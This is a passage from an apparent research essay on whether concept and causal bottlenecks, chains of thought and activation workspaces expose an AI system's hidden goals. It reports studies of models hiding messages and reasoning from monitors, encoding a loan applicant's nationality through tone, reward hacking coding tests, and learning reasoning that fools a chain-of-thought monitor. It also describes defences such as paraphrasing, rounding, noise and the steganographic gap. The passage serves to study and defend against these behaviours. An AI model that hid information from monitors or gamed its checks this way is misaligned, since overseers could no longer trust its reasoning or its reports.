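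*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) addresses the problem by changing the training objective. The usual concept loss requires only that the concept be predictable from the variable, so the variable can also carry other information. The paper's "minimal" models must also predict the variable from the concept. Anything in Storm that doesn't follow from whether there is a storm would make that prediction worse.

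Labels can also remove reasoning shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained a model on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. Without concept labels, it scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2.

An easier remedy may be to use the same variables for several tasks. Marconato and colleagues trained a model to add pairs of digits, and it scored 0 at identifying the digits. Another model, trained to multiply them, scored 37.6. A model trained to do both scored 99.8, because very few wrong readings of the digits give both the right sum and the right product. This seems the most promising remedy for a causal model, because one variable can have many effects. If Storm were also used to predict flooding and flight delays, a value inflated because of ice or a contract would make those predictions less accurate.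 The remedy would work only if all the predictions used the same value of Storm.

### The case for some leakage

Most researchers in this field consider leakage a defect, but Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with an incomplete list of concepts often needs it. On the bird task with 22 of the 112 concepts, an independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A model with 500 additional unlabeled numbers identified 73.3 per cent and predicted the concepts about as accurately as the bottleneck did.

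He calls leakage benign only if each concept has its own identifiable part of the bottleneck, whatever else the bottleneck carries. To encourage this, he uses the same kind of training penalty as Marcou and colleagues, which penalizes the model for answers that are still wrong after all the concepts have been corrected.

With this penalty, the leaky model also seemed to use the concepts sensibly. Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five variables that mattered most to each model for each species. On average, the leaky and independent models shared 4.3 of the five, compared with 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starting points. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0.

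This is good evidence that a model can use its concepts as intended despite leakage, but it doesn't show that leakage is safe. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may help a model exploit misleading patterns in its data, and he sets that worry aside because it applies to neural networks in general. For a bottleneck meant to expose goals, the useful part of his definition is that each concept keeps its own place. A reader at least knows which part of the model is unreadable when the extra information sits in separate, unlabeled numbers, but will probably mistake it for a belief about the weather if it is mixed into the Storm variable.

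### Human labels or ordinary language

The words in a chain of thought start with meanings, even though nobody labels them. Pretraining on a huge amount of human text teaches a model to use "storm" roughly as people do, in news reports, novels and insurance claims. This is a strong version of training one variable on many tasks.

Reinforcement learning can then make those meanings less stable. If it rewards only the final answer, it resembles joint training with λ set to zero, because no term in the objective penalises the model for using words in a new way. The main protection is that the model starts with the usual meanings. A private meaning for "storm" helps only if the model both writes and later reads the word in that sense, and training may never produce both changes together.

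But chains of thought sometimes become hard to read. In January 2025, DeepSeek introduced its R1 model along with R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero's chains of thought were often hard to read and mixed several languages. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, and reported that this slightly reduced performance. That reward is a crude counterpart of the concept loss, and it too lowered accuracy.

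Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 reasoning models and found that many wrote partly illegible reasoning followed by clear answers. Accuracy fell by about half when a model had to rely on only the legible parts, which suggests that the illegible parts helped it reach correct answers. However, when the same model attempted a question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were no more likely to be right. Some of the illegible text may therefore be a harmless by-product of training rather than a private language. Deliberately hidden messages are a separate problem.

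The trend since then isn't simply towards gibberish. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was harder to monitor mainly because it wrote less.

Drift in text is often easier to notice than drift in a variable. Readers can tell that something has changed when a sentence switches between languages or makes no grammatical sense, but a storm probability of 0.37 looks as normal as one of 0.20. Text can also drift invisibly if a familiar word takes on a slightly different meaning in a fluent sentence, and the reader then has no true value to compare it with.

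Where reliable labels exist, they probably fix meaning more firmly than ordinary language does. A designer can train the encoder on them, stop the outcome from influencing the encoder, and test the variable against new labels for as long as the system is in use. If Storm is too high on icy days, weather records will show it. No one can test the word "storm" in a chain of thought as directly. But labels fix a variable's meaning only for labeled cases, and someone has to decide in advance which variables to label. Ordinary language covers far more, including considerations that no designer thought of.

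The variables that matter most for finding a hidden goal may well have no labels. Weather stations record storms, but no dataset records whether an operator can be persuaded to renew a contract or how carefully a reviewer checks forecasts. A designer could let the system learn such variables from the final predictions, but that risks reasoning shortcuts. The designer could instead have another model label them, but the labels would include that model's mistakes.

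Like a chain of thought, Scientist AI's sentences rely instead on using the same words in many contexts to keep their meaning stable. The experiment with sums and products gives this approach some support, since two tasks were enough to recover the digits. But the researchers could check those digits against the true ones, and there may be no record to check a sentence such as "the reviewer rarely checks the forecasts" against.

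## Can legible variables carry hidden information?

When a variable drifts, the extra information it carries is a by-product of training. One part of a system might also learn steganography, which means hiding information where only another part will find it. Steganography covers two skills, one much harder than the other.

Hiding reasoning in ordinary text is much harder than hiding a message in it. A prisoner who already knows the date of an escape can hide it in a letter about the weather. To hide a long multiplication in the same letter, the prisoner would have to conceal each intermediate result in a sentence about the weather, then recover it to compute the next one.

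### Photographs hidden in maps

The best-known case of a neural network hiding information comes from CycleGAN, a method for turning one kind of image into another without matched examples. The task involved no secret message and no one to hide it from. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. A mapping network turned photographs into maps, and a photo network turned maps into photographs. Two other networks, called discriminators, judged whether the resulting maps and photographs looked real. Training also penalised any difference between a photograph and the version produced by passing it through the mapping network and then the photo network.

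The map was meant to represent what was in the photograph. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives the example of the network learning that a certain cluster of pixels represents a building. But a map leaves out details such as trees and the colours of roofs, so a vast number of photographs fit the same map, and no network could recover the right one from what a person sees on it. Yet the reconstructions were nearly perfect. In one, a pattern of black dots reappeared on a white roof that the map showed as solid grey.

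Chu and colleagues increased the contrast in parts of the map that looked blank and found faint, fine-grained variation. Adding random noise of about 1 per cent of the brightness range changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Compressing the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across the map had little effect, so most of the photographic detail must have been in the fine variation, not in the visible roads and buildings. They also edited a tree into a field in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the photo network's reconstruction contained both trees.

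Joint training was enough to produce this. Suppose that, by chance, photographs with dotted roofs lead to maps with slightly different greys. The photo network can reduce its error by drawing dots wherever it receives those greys, and the mapping network can then reduce the same error by making the greys more distinct. Training works backwards from the error through the photo network, so it adjusts the mapping network towards the tiny changes that the photo network responds to. Chu and colleagues found that, as training went on, smaller and smaller changes to a map could make the photo network produce a chosen photograph. The discriminators didn't prevent this, because the maps still looked like maps.

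A causal bottleneck trained end to end is set up in much the same way. The encoder and decoder share a prediction loss, and the concept loss only keeps the variables close to their labels. A map, though, has far more room for hidden detail than a short list of variables.

### Readable text between two trained steps

Replacing the map with sentences doesn't remove the problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, trained a language model to summarise a loan application and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. They constructed the data so that the applicant's finances indicated the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time and the applicant's nationality indicated it every time. A decision earned 1 point if it was right and lost 1 if it was wrong, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

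0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the summary for the decision that followed, and the model's score rose above this limit. A monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. But when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the score fell sharply. The model had learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for English applicants than for Welsh ones.

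The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and conveyed it indirectly.

A natural language autoencoder is even closer to CycleGAN. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, jointly trained one model to describe a language model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. They point out that this objective does not require the text to be readable. They kept it readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries and then penalising large changes in how the describing model writes.

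Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested toy versions in which the true content was known exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the two models developed private codes, which were false statements that the reconstruction depended on. By contrast, the reconstructions from a released version built on a seven-billion-parameter model survived paraphrasing, so they depended on the gist of the description rather than on a code in its exact wording.

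Longer joint training can also make such descriptions less reliable, even when they contain no hidden code. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that training made the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that performance on all its tests improved early in training, but that extended training could lower performance on some auditing tests.

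### Messages and reasoning in a chain of thought

Current models learn to hide messages in text much more easily than they learn to hide reasoning. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) asked models to write an ordinary answer to one task and hide in it the numbers belonging to another. They supplied the numbers in the prompt when testing messaging, but made the model compute each number from the one before when testing reasoning.

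With reinforcement learning, a mid-sized model learned to hide messages almost perfectly in about a hundred training steps. When it also had to compute the numbers, it got only 69 per cent of them right after 760 steps, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It was reliable on the first number but close to chance from the third onwards. Schulz and colleagues saw the same pattern in models that they only prompted, and they think those models computed the first few numbers internally and then recorded them. When they instead trained models on worked examples, some learned hidden reasoning, but this took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as learning to hide messages. Others never learned it in the time allowed.

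Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning requires a model to do too much at once: recover the last concealed number, compute the next, conceal that, and keep the visible answer sensible. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the one task on which hidden reasoning succeeded under every training method they tried. The visible answer to that task consisted largely of arbitrary choices, so the model could conceal information in them without interfering with anything else. Given only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 got 92 per cent of the hidden answers right, compared with 46 per cent when it had to answer immediately. A large open-weight model learned to hide its reasoning when the researchers gave it a method of concealment but rewarded only the final answer.

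These results are reassuring about current chains of thought and fit OpenAI's finding of no such reasoning in GPT-6 Astra. But Schulz and colleagues applied their strongest training to models less capable than the frontier, and the transcripts of real agents contain many arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code, that could carry hidden information.

A model can also make use of a single hidden result. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, taught GPT-3.5 to conceal one intermediate conclusion about a user and then use it. The model's answers matched the user's political views 80 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent when it answered directly. This is closer to storing one result for later use than to carrying out a long hidden calculation.

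### What an encoder has to hide

None of these experiments used a causal bottleneck, but we can infer that a bottleneck probably protects less against concealment than a chain of thought does. If a language model has to write to work out a long plan, it must hide the planning itself, which is the harder skill. A bottleneck's encoder can finish computing in its own layers before it sets any variables, so it only needs the easier skill of passing on a hidden result, which the decoder can learn to read during end-to-end training.

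The encoder's depth still limits how long a plan it can work out. Training only on line failures also wouldn't teach the power-line forecaster's encoder to send messages about the contract. Something in training or selection would have to favour renewals for that to happen.

What a message can achieve depends on the decoder. Suppose the display shows a storm probability of 0.20, but the exact value is 0.2003. The simple decoder gives

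0.05 + 0.25 × 0.2003 = 0.100075,

so the extra digits make no practical difference. A neural network in its place could learn to respond to them by forecasting 0.15. A strict bottleneck is supposed to rule out a forecast of 0.15 when Storm is 0.20. It still does so for the exact values, but the reader sees only the rounded ones.

### Removing the message

The usual defence against messages hidden in text is to have another model paraphrase the text. In most of their tests, Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-3.5 to rewrite answers in which the stronger GPT-4 had hidden messages. Under the right conditions, no more than about 3 bits per kilobyte of text got through. Paraphrasing barely affected the quality of answers to mathematics questions but reduced it by 8 per cent on more open-ended requests. Roger and Greenblatt estimated that, at October 2023 prices and speeds, paraphrasing would add 5 per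 cent to the price of running GPT-4 and 50 per cent to the delay.

The paraphrasing model must be too weak to understand the hidden message and preserve it, so it may also be too weak to rewrite difficult material. For example, it may fail to identify which lines of code can be swapped without breaking the program. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), an earlier paper by Schulz, warns that a model trained with a paraphraser in place might learn to hide information in ways that survive paraphrasing. The paper suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only when the model is in use. If performance doesn't fall, that is some evidence the model wasn't relying on hidden content.

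Rounding can remove information hidden in a number, much as paraphrasing can remove information hidden in a sentence. If the decoder receives Storm only to the nearest 0.05, it can't distinguish 0.2003 from 0.20. Rounding changes Storm by at most 0.025 and the simple decoder's forecast by at most about 0.006. Designers have to round the value the decoder receives, because rounding only the displayed value would make the problem worse. The encoder can still send a message by moving Storm to the next permitted value. Coarser rounding leaves it fewer values to choose from but makes the forecasts less accurate.

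Adding noise to the variables can also remove fine detail, though it makes every forecast slightly less accurate. In CycleGAN, a barely visible amount of noise was enough to ruin the reconstruction. Noise also provides a test. A change of 0.01 in Storm should move the simple decoder's forecast by only 0.0025. If the same change moves a neural network decoder's forecast much more, that decoder is responding to details that a reader would probably overlook. However, an encoder and decoder trained together with the noise might learn a signal that survives it, just as a language model might learn to encode information that survives paraphrasing. With many variables, the decoder could also average out much of the noise.

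Training the decoder separately prevents the two parts from developing a code together. Dingeto replaced the jointly trained decoder with one that had never seen the other model's descriptions. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims kept their effect. In a concept bottleneck, separate training usually reduces accuracy somewhat, as it did for Koh and colleagues' bird classifier.

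A separate decoder isn't enough to prevent hidden information if the encoder still learns from the final result. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded each summary according to the decision of a fixed model, and the summarising model learned to influence that decision through the tone of its summaries. When they stopped rewarding the summary for the decision, the score stayed at roughly 0.4, the most a model could earn without using nationality, and changing the nationality no longer affected the decisions. The equivalent for a bottleneck is sequential training, in which the outcome never influences the encoder, though information can still leak accidentally.

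### Comparing the intended reader with an outsider

A separately trained reader can also help to detect hidden content. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) define steganography by how much more a text helps its intended reader than it helps an outsider of similar ability who doesn't know the code. Suppose a model answers 50 per cent of questions correctly without its chain of thought and 90 per cent with it, while the same text raises an outside model's score only from 50 to 60 per cent. The gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the steganographic gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the first model's gain gives 0.75, so the outsider misses three quarters of the benefit that the first model gets from the text.

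In one test, a model trained to use a private vocabulary had a gap of 0.92 when the outsider had none of the vocabulary and 0.29 when it had part of it. Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to train a paraphraser. They penalised it for changing the model's answers, so it couldn't reduce the gap just by destroying the hidden content. It learned to rewrite that content in a form the outsider could use, which nearly eliminated the gap.

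For a causal bottleneck, the intended reader would be the bottleneck's own decoder, and the outsider could be a similar decoder trained only on the true values of the variables. The comparison doesn't require examples of text or values without hidden content. But the auditor has to choose a task that the hidden content helps with, and a performance gap may only mean that the outsider is less capable. A system that recognised the test could also hide the gap by performing badly on purpose.

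The gap can also be zero when there is a hidden influence. Anwar and colleagues trained a smaller model on the loan task and found that it and an untrained copy both predicted the decision from the summary about 88 per cent of the time. Any capable model could pick up the tone, so the summaries weren't steganographic by their definition, even though nationality had shaped them. With longer training, Farquhar and colleagues' model had switched to a strategy that did depend on coordination between the summary and the decision. If the power-line forecaster raised Storm to 0.40 to win a contract renewal, there would again be no gap, because an honest decoder would also turn 0.40 into a forecast of 0.15.

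## Would a smaller bottleneck bring goal-related computation into view?

Rounding a variable leaves less room for a hidden message, and so does shrinking the whole bottleneck, especially if an honest forecast needs nearly all the bits that can reach the decoder. But a small bottleneck doesn't limit what the encoder computes before passing anything on, and the encoder may need to pass on very little to serve a hidden goal.

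### What a bottleneck can carry

A bottleneck's capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states it can be in. Ten yes-or-no variables have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so they carry at most 10 bits. If the same ten variables are probabilities to three decimal places, each can take 1,001 values, and the limit is

10 × log₂ 1,001 = 99.7 bits.

As 32-bit numbers, they could hold up to 320 bits. The diagram shows ten labeled variables in all three cases.

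Capacity matters because of a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which says that processing a signal can't add information about where it came from. If the prediction depends on the input X only through the variables Z, then

I(X; prediction) ≤ I(X; Z) ≤ H(Z),

where I is mutual information and H(Z), the uncertainty about Z, can't exceed the capacity. This holds for any decoder, however large, as long as there is no side path. A 10-bit bottleneck therefore couldn't smuggle through a photograph, as CycleGAN's maps did.

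A small bottleneck also lets a reader check everything that happens after it. If the bottleneck has ten yes-or-no variables, even a huge neural network decoder is equivalent to a table with 1,024 rows, which an auditor could print and search for strange forecasts. The table for ten three-decimal probabilities would have about 10³⁰ rows, too many to check.

But a hidden goal may need much less than 10 bits. Suppose the power-line forecaster's contract is due for renewal on 1 per cent of days. Telling the decoder each day whether it is due would take, on average, only

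−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 = 0.08 bits.

By comparison, if the line fails on 10 per cent of days, a perfect forecast needs 0.47 bits. One yes-or-no variable is enough both to report the weather and to win the renewal. The encoder can report the weather on 99 days out of 100 and report a storm whenever the contract is due. The decoder then forecasts 0.30, well above the 0.15 that wins a renewal.

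An encoder can pursue some goals without using extra capacity. If it adds 0.20 to Storm every day, and the total never exceeds 1, Z carries as much information about the weather as before, because anyone who knew about the addition could subtract it. Limiting capacity can't reveal this kind of exaggeration, but comparing Storm with weather records could.

### What training discards

The information-bottleneck objective is a standard way to make a model keep only useful information. Training chooses the encoder that minimises

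I(X; Z) − β × I(Z; Y),

where Y is the outcome and β is a positive number. The first term charges for every bit that Z carries about the input, and the second gives credit for every bit it carries about the outcome. Roughly speaking, a further bit about the input survives only if it provides at least 1/β bits about the outcome.

This supports the case for a narrow bottleneck. Leaving repairs aside, the renewal date doesn't help predict whether the line will fail, so keeping it uses capacity without improving the forecast. If training rewards only accurate forecasts, information about the contract should be among the first things the model discards.

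The order could reverse if anything in training or selection also favours renewals. Suppose the developer keeps whichever version of the forecaster wins the most contracts. Dropping the renewal date would remove only 0.08 bits per forecast but lose all of the advantage. Rounding Storm from two decimal places to one would reduce its capacity by 3.2 bits and change the simple decoder's forecast by at most 0.0125. A training process that had to reduce the number of bits would probably remove the fine detail about the weather first. This is a conjecture based on the value of each bit, not an experimental result. A goal that acts on one day in 10,000 would use even less information, about 0.0015 bits per forecast, so a penalty on average information would put almost no pressure on it.

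A shorter list of concepts usually makes predictions less accurate. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's independently trained model identified fewer than half of the birds, while Koh and colleagues' model, which had all 112, identified about three quarters. The difference suggests that shortening the list can reduce accuracy substantially, but it doesn't show which information a model loses first.

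The loss of accuracy also creates an incentive during training to put extra information into the remaining variables. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) mention in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a very restricted channel might similarly encourage steganography in language models by rewarding them for packing as much as possible into each token. They aren't sure that this argument outweighs those on the other side.

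Some of the models that Debole and colleagues tested keep the list of concepts unchanged but penalise the decoder for using many of them. This gives the reader fewer weights to check, but the encoder can still send extra information through the concepts that the decoder uses.

Narrowing the bottleneck can also leave performance unchanged if the model wasn't using the extra capacity. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, using a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a long list of numbers that blends the candidate tokens according to their probabilities. When the researchers restricted each blend to its eight likeliest candidates, the model did as well as before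 on tests of coding, mathematics and science.

Even this restricted channel is wide compared with a causal bottleneck. If the vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, as in the earlier Gemma 3 models, naming eight candidates at one position takes up to 8 × 18 = 144 bits. A block has 256 positions, so naming the candidates for a whole block takes up to about 37,000 bits, not counting their probabilities.

### Carrying a result and computing it

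A bottleneck's capacity limits the size of the result that passes through it, but not the amount of computation that produces it. Deciding whether a very large number is prime can take a lot of calculation, but the answer fits in one bit. Similarly, the forecaster's encoder might work out who reviews the contract, which forecasts they check and how large an error they would forgive, and then need to pass on only "raise this forecast".

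The protection that necessity gives to CoT monitoring doesn't transfer to a single bottleneck, however narrow. A chain of thought is revealing because long calculations have to pass through it before they are finished, not because its tokens are small. The input to a causal bottleneck passes through the variables only once, after the encoder has finished, so an unfinished plan never has to appear in them.

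A narrower bottleneck could even hide more of the plan. With one bit, the reader sees only "storm", while a wider bottleneck might have room for variables such as "the reviewer rarely checks forecasts", which would be evidence of what the system was doing.

### Measuring the distance between readable steps

A series of readable steps with little computation between them would restore the protection. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring how far a system is from this by its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation it can carry out without passing through a readable step.

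The depth calculation treats the model as a circuit of simple operations, each combining at most two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step, so adding 1,024 numbers in pairs has a depth of ten. The model's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without a limit on size, an enormous table of answers would make every model look shallow. Researchers usually can't find the shallowest circuit, but any circuit of reasonable size that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth.

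For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the width of each layer and S is the length of the text in tokens. They round each logarithm up. With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is

100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600.

Doubling the number of layers would double this, but doubling the width would raise it only to 9,000, so a model can grow much larger without becoming much deeper.

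Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model they examined and 11,662 for the largest. Sheffield and colleagues got 1,954 for the same smallest model because they allow each operation to do more and count more operations as simultaneous. The ratio between two models' bounds, calculated the same way, is therefore more informative than either bound alone.

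By their count, no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. They estimate that, on current trends, depth will double only every three to four years. A change in design could increase it much faster. A model that reasoned for 1,000 steps by feeding its internal state back into itself, without writing readable tokens, would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass. They quote Pachocki as saying that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That rules out an extreme change, but it leaves room for a doubling, which would otherwise take three to four years.

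The theory behind the measure rests partly on conjecture. Complexity theorists widely believe that shallow circuits can't solve some problems that ordinary computers can solve in a reasonable time, such as planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions step by step under uncertainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect that a shallow network would struggle to do much planning in one pass. But the theory describes problems that grow without limit, so we can't use it to determine whether a plan to win one contract needs a depth of 500 or 50,000.

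Depth can also overstate how much hidden reasoning a model can do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth, but about 12,200 of its steps come from repeatedly rescaling small tables of 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues point out that these operations have no learned parameters and clearly can't carry out dangerous reasoning. They consider the high score a flaw in their definition of depth.

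### What counts as a readable step

The calculated depth depends heavily on which steps we call readable. For DiffusionGemma, Engels and colleagues calculated a depth of 608,016 if nothing that passes between revisions is readable, which is 28.6 times the depth of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If all of it is readable, the depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

To decide between them, the researchers examined the candidates left after restricting the blends. When they kept only tokens with a probability above 0.03, which also preserved performance, most matched or resembled the final token at that position or one nearby. When they kept eight candidates per position, many were hard to interpret. The model was often almost certain of its first choice by then, so the other seven were fairly arbitrary. This is good evidence that the blends mostly hold guesses about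 the text, although the researchers warn that models trained differently might use the blends in less readable ways.

Sheffield and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which DiffusionGemma has high depth. A step counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce it from material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. Later training must not add outputs that people can't understand or use existing ones to encode some other kind of data. It also must not work backwards through the step to adjust whatever came before it, because this can make small changes to the step that help the next part of the model but mean nothing to a person.

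Joint training of a causal bottleneck traces the error in the forecast back through Storm to the encoder. By this standard, then, a jointly trained Storm wouldn't count as a readable step, and the system's depth would run from the weather readings to the forecast. Sequential training avoids this problem. But the standard doesn't test whether a step stays legible, so a chain of thought that turned into gibberish during ordinary reinforcement learning would still count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want developers to be able to calculate depth before training a model.

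### A causal graph with many small steps

A causal graph could in principle meet the requirement better than a single bottleneck does. Suppose the power-line forecaster works through a chain:

weather readings → Storm → wind on the line → strain → failure

If each variable depends only on the one before it, and each link is a small table, the links do very little hidden computation. A 600-step plan must pass through at least 59 intermediate variables if no link can do more than ten steps. Limiting capacity is useful in such a chain because, if only 10 bits pass at each stage, everything the system has worked out so far must fit into one of 1,024 states. The system would also have to carry the intermediate results of a plan about the contract's reviewer in variables that are supposed to describe wind and strain. That would require hidden reasoning, which is much harder for current language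 models than hiding a message.

A real causal graph would probably give much less protection than this. The chain above has only three variables between the readings and the forecast, because its length depends on how storms break power lines, not on how long a plan takes to work out. The first link is also hard to keep small, since turning weather readings or an x-ray into a variable may take a large network, and all of that network's computation happens before the first readable value.

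If a large network sets every variable, the extra variables don't reduce the opaque serial depth. That depth is the length of the longest unreadable stretch of computation, so a graph of 50 variables is as deep as its deepest network, even if the other 49 links are simple. The same is true if any network can read the original weather data directly, because the last one could then do all the planning itself.

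Scientist AI is one such case. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the Explainer proposes readable statements, but the same neural Predictor evaluates each of them. If the statements count as readable, the longest stretch of hidden computation is roughly one pass through the Predictor or the Explainer, whichever is deeper. This is about the same as for a chain of thought from a transformer of equal depth. Answering directly, without statements, also takes one pass, so adding an explanation doesn't improve this measure. A plan would have to leave some trace in the statements only if it were too long to compute in one pass.

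The statements are most likely to affect the answer when the direct answer is unreliable. For example, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a proof sketch may justify more confidence in a mathematical conjecture than the Predictor could reach in one pass. A power-line forecast may be too easy to need such statements, because the network could estimate the risk of failure immediately.

A designer could try to make each network wide and shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automated calculator to compare two designs with similar numbers of active parameters. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, had a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The comparison exaggerates the advantage, because the mixture-of-experts model had fewer layers and the researchers measured it on much shorter texts. It still shows that a large network needn't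 be deep, though it doesn't show whether shallow networks could set the variables accurately.

Even many shallow steps might not show why each one follows from the last. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a diffusion model whose text changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7" between revisions. A reader can understand both sentences and see that the model's best guess has changed, but not why. Engels and colleagues call understanding the intermediate states variable transparency, and understanding why they change algorithmic transparency. A chain of thought often provides both, because models learn to reason from text in which people wrote out their reasons. A causal graph can provide algorithmic transparency only if its links, as well as its variables, are simple enough to read.

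### Do models already have a narrow workspace?

Some evidence suggests that language models already send much of their deliberate reasoning through a small, readable part of their activations. If so, a reader might see a goal there even when the model writes nothing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of "global workspace" in several Claude models.

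For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in the model's activations that, on average across 1,000 prompts, made the model more likely to produce that token then or later. About 25 of these directions were typically active at once in the model's middle layers, and together they accounted for no more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

These few directions had a large effect on the model's reasoning. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model represented "spider" internally, though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such replacements changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer as expected 70 per cent of the time. In another test, the researchers split the model's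 full representation of each unspoken concept into a part inside the workspace and a part outside it. Replacing the inside part redirected 61 per cent of answers, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part. When they held the workspace fixed, replacing the outside part redirected only 6 per cent.

The workspace could also reveal intentions. In a model trained to write malicious code, the active words included "secretly" and "trick". This is the best evidence here that a narrow bottleneck might make goal-related computation visible, since a small set of readable concepts contained signs of a goal.

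However, the model did much of its processing without the workspace. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace as the model processed a Spanish passage, and asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in roughly the right place, but the width appeared as a number in the workspace only when the researchers asked a question that required it.

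A hidden goal might work in either way. If the forecaster had to devise a new plan for winning a renewal, concepts such as "contract" and "reviewer" would probably appear in the workspace. If training had built in a habit of raising forecasts near the renewal date, the habit might run automatically, as the line breaks did. The researchers didn't test a forecaster like this, so both are conjectures. Their method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and it produces little readable content in the first third of the model.

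The workspace is also less of a bottleneck than it first appears. Specifying which 25 tokens are active, from a vocabulary of 100,000, takes about 330 bits, and specifying how strongly each is active takes more. The model can also use all the activations outside the workspace, which form a very large side path around the bottleneck.

Suppressing the ten most active workspace directions at each position across many layers left the model able to classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost all questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working. A tighter limit on internal reasoning might therefore push some of that reasoning into the text, if the model has room to write. A causal bottleneck doesn't provide that room, and training under such a limit might instead teach the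 encoder to do more of the reasoning automatically, which would leave less of it visible to a reader.

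## What happens when a monitor's verdict feeds back into training?

A developer who finds signs of a bad goal in a model's reasoning can block the model's answers or stop using it. The developer can also train the model until the signs disappear, but the bad behaviour may remain.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed this problem in 2025 with models that wrote code. The models could reward hack, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend, such as passing the tests without solving the task. Korbak and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models often announce such plans in their chains of thought, with phrases like "Let's hack". Baker and colleagues also tried making a monitor's verdict on the chain of thought part of the reward. Zhou and Tao (2026) summarise the result in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*: penalising suspicious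 reasoning can suppress the visible evidence faster than the hacking itself.

### Training against a monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, based one experiment on the OpenAI study. They gave a small language model programming problems with two tests each, and rewarded it if its program passed both. It could pass by solving the problem or by writing code that only returned the two expected answers. A third, hidden test showed which it had done. The researchers first trained the model briefly on examples of cheating so that it would try both approaches.

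The monitor was another copy of the original model. It read the problem and the chain of thought but not the program, and the model earned more reward when the monitor judged that the model wasn't cheating. For about 400 training steps, the model cheated less. Then the model began to write reasoning that fooled the monitor, and the cheating returned.

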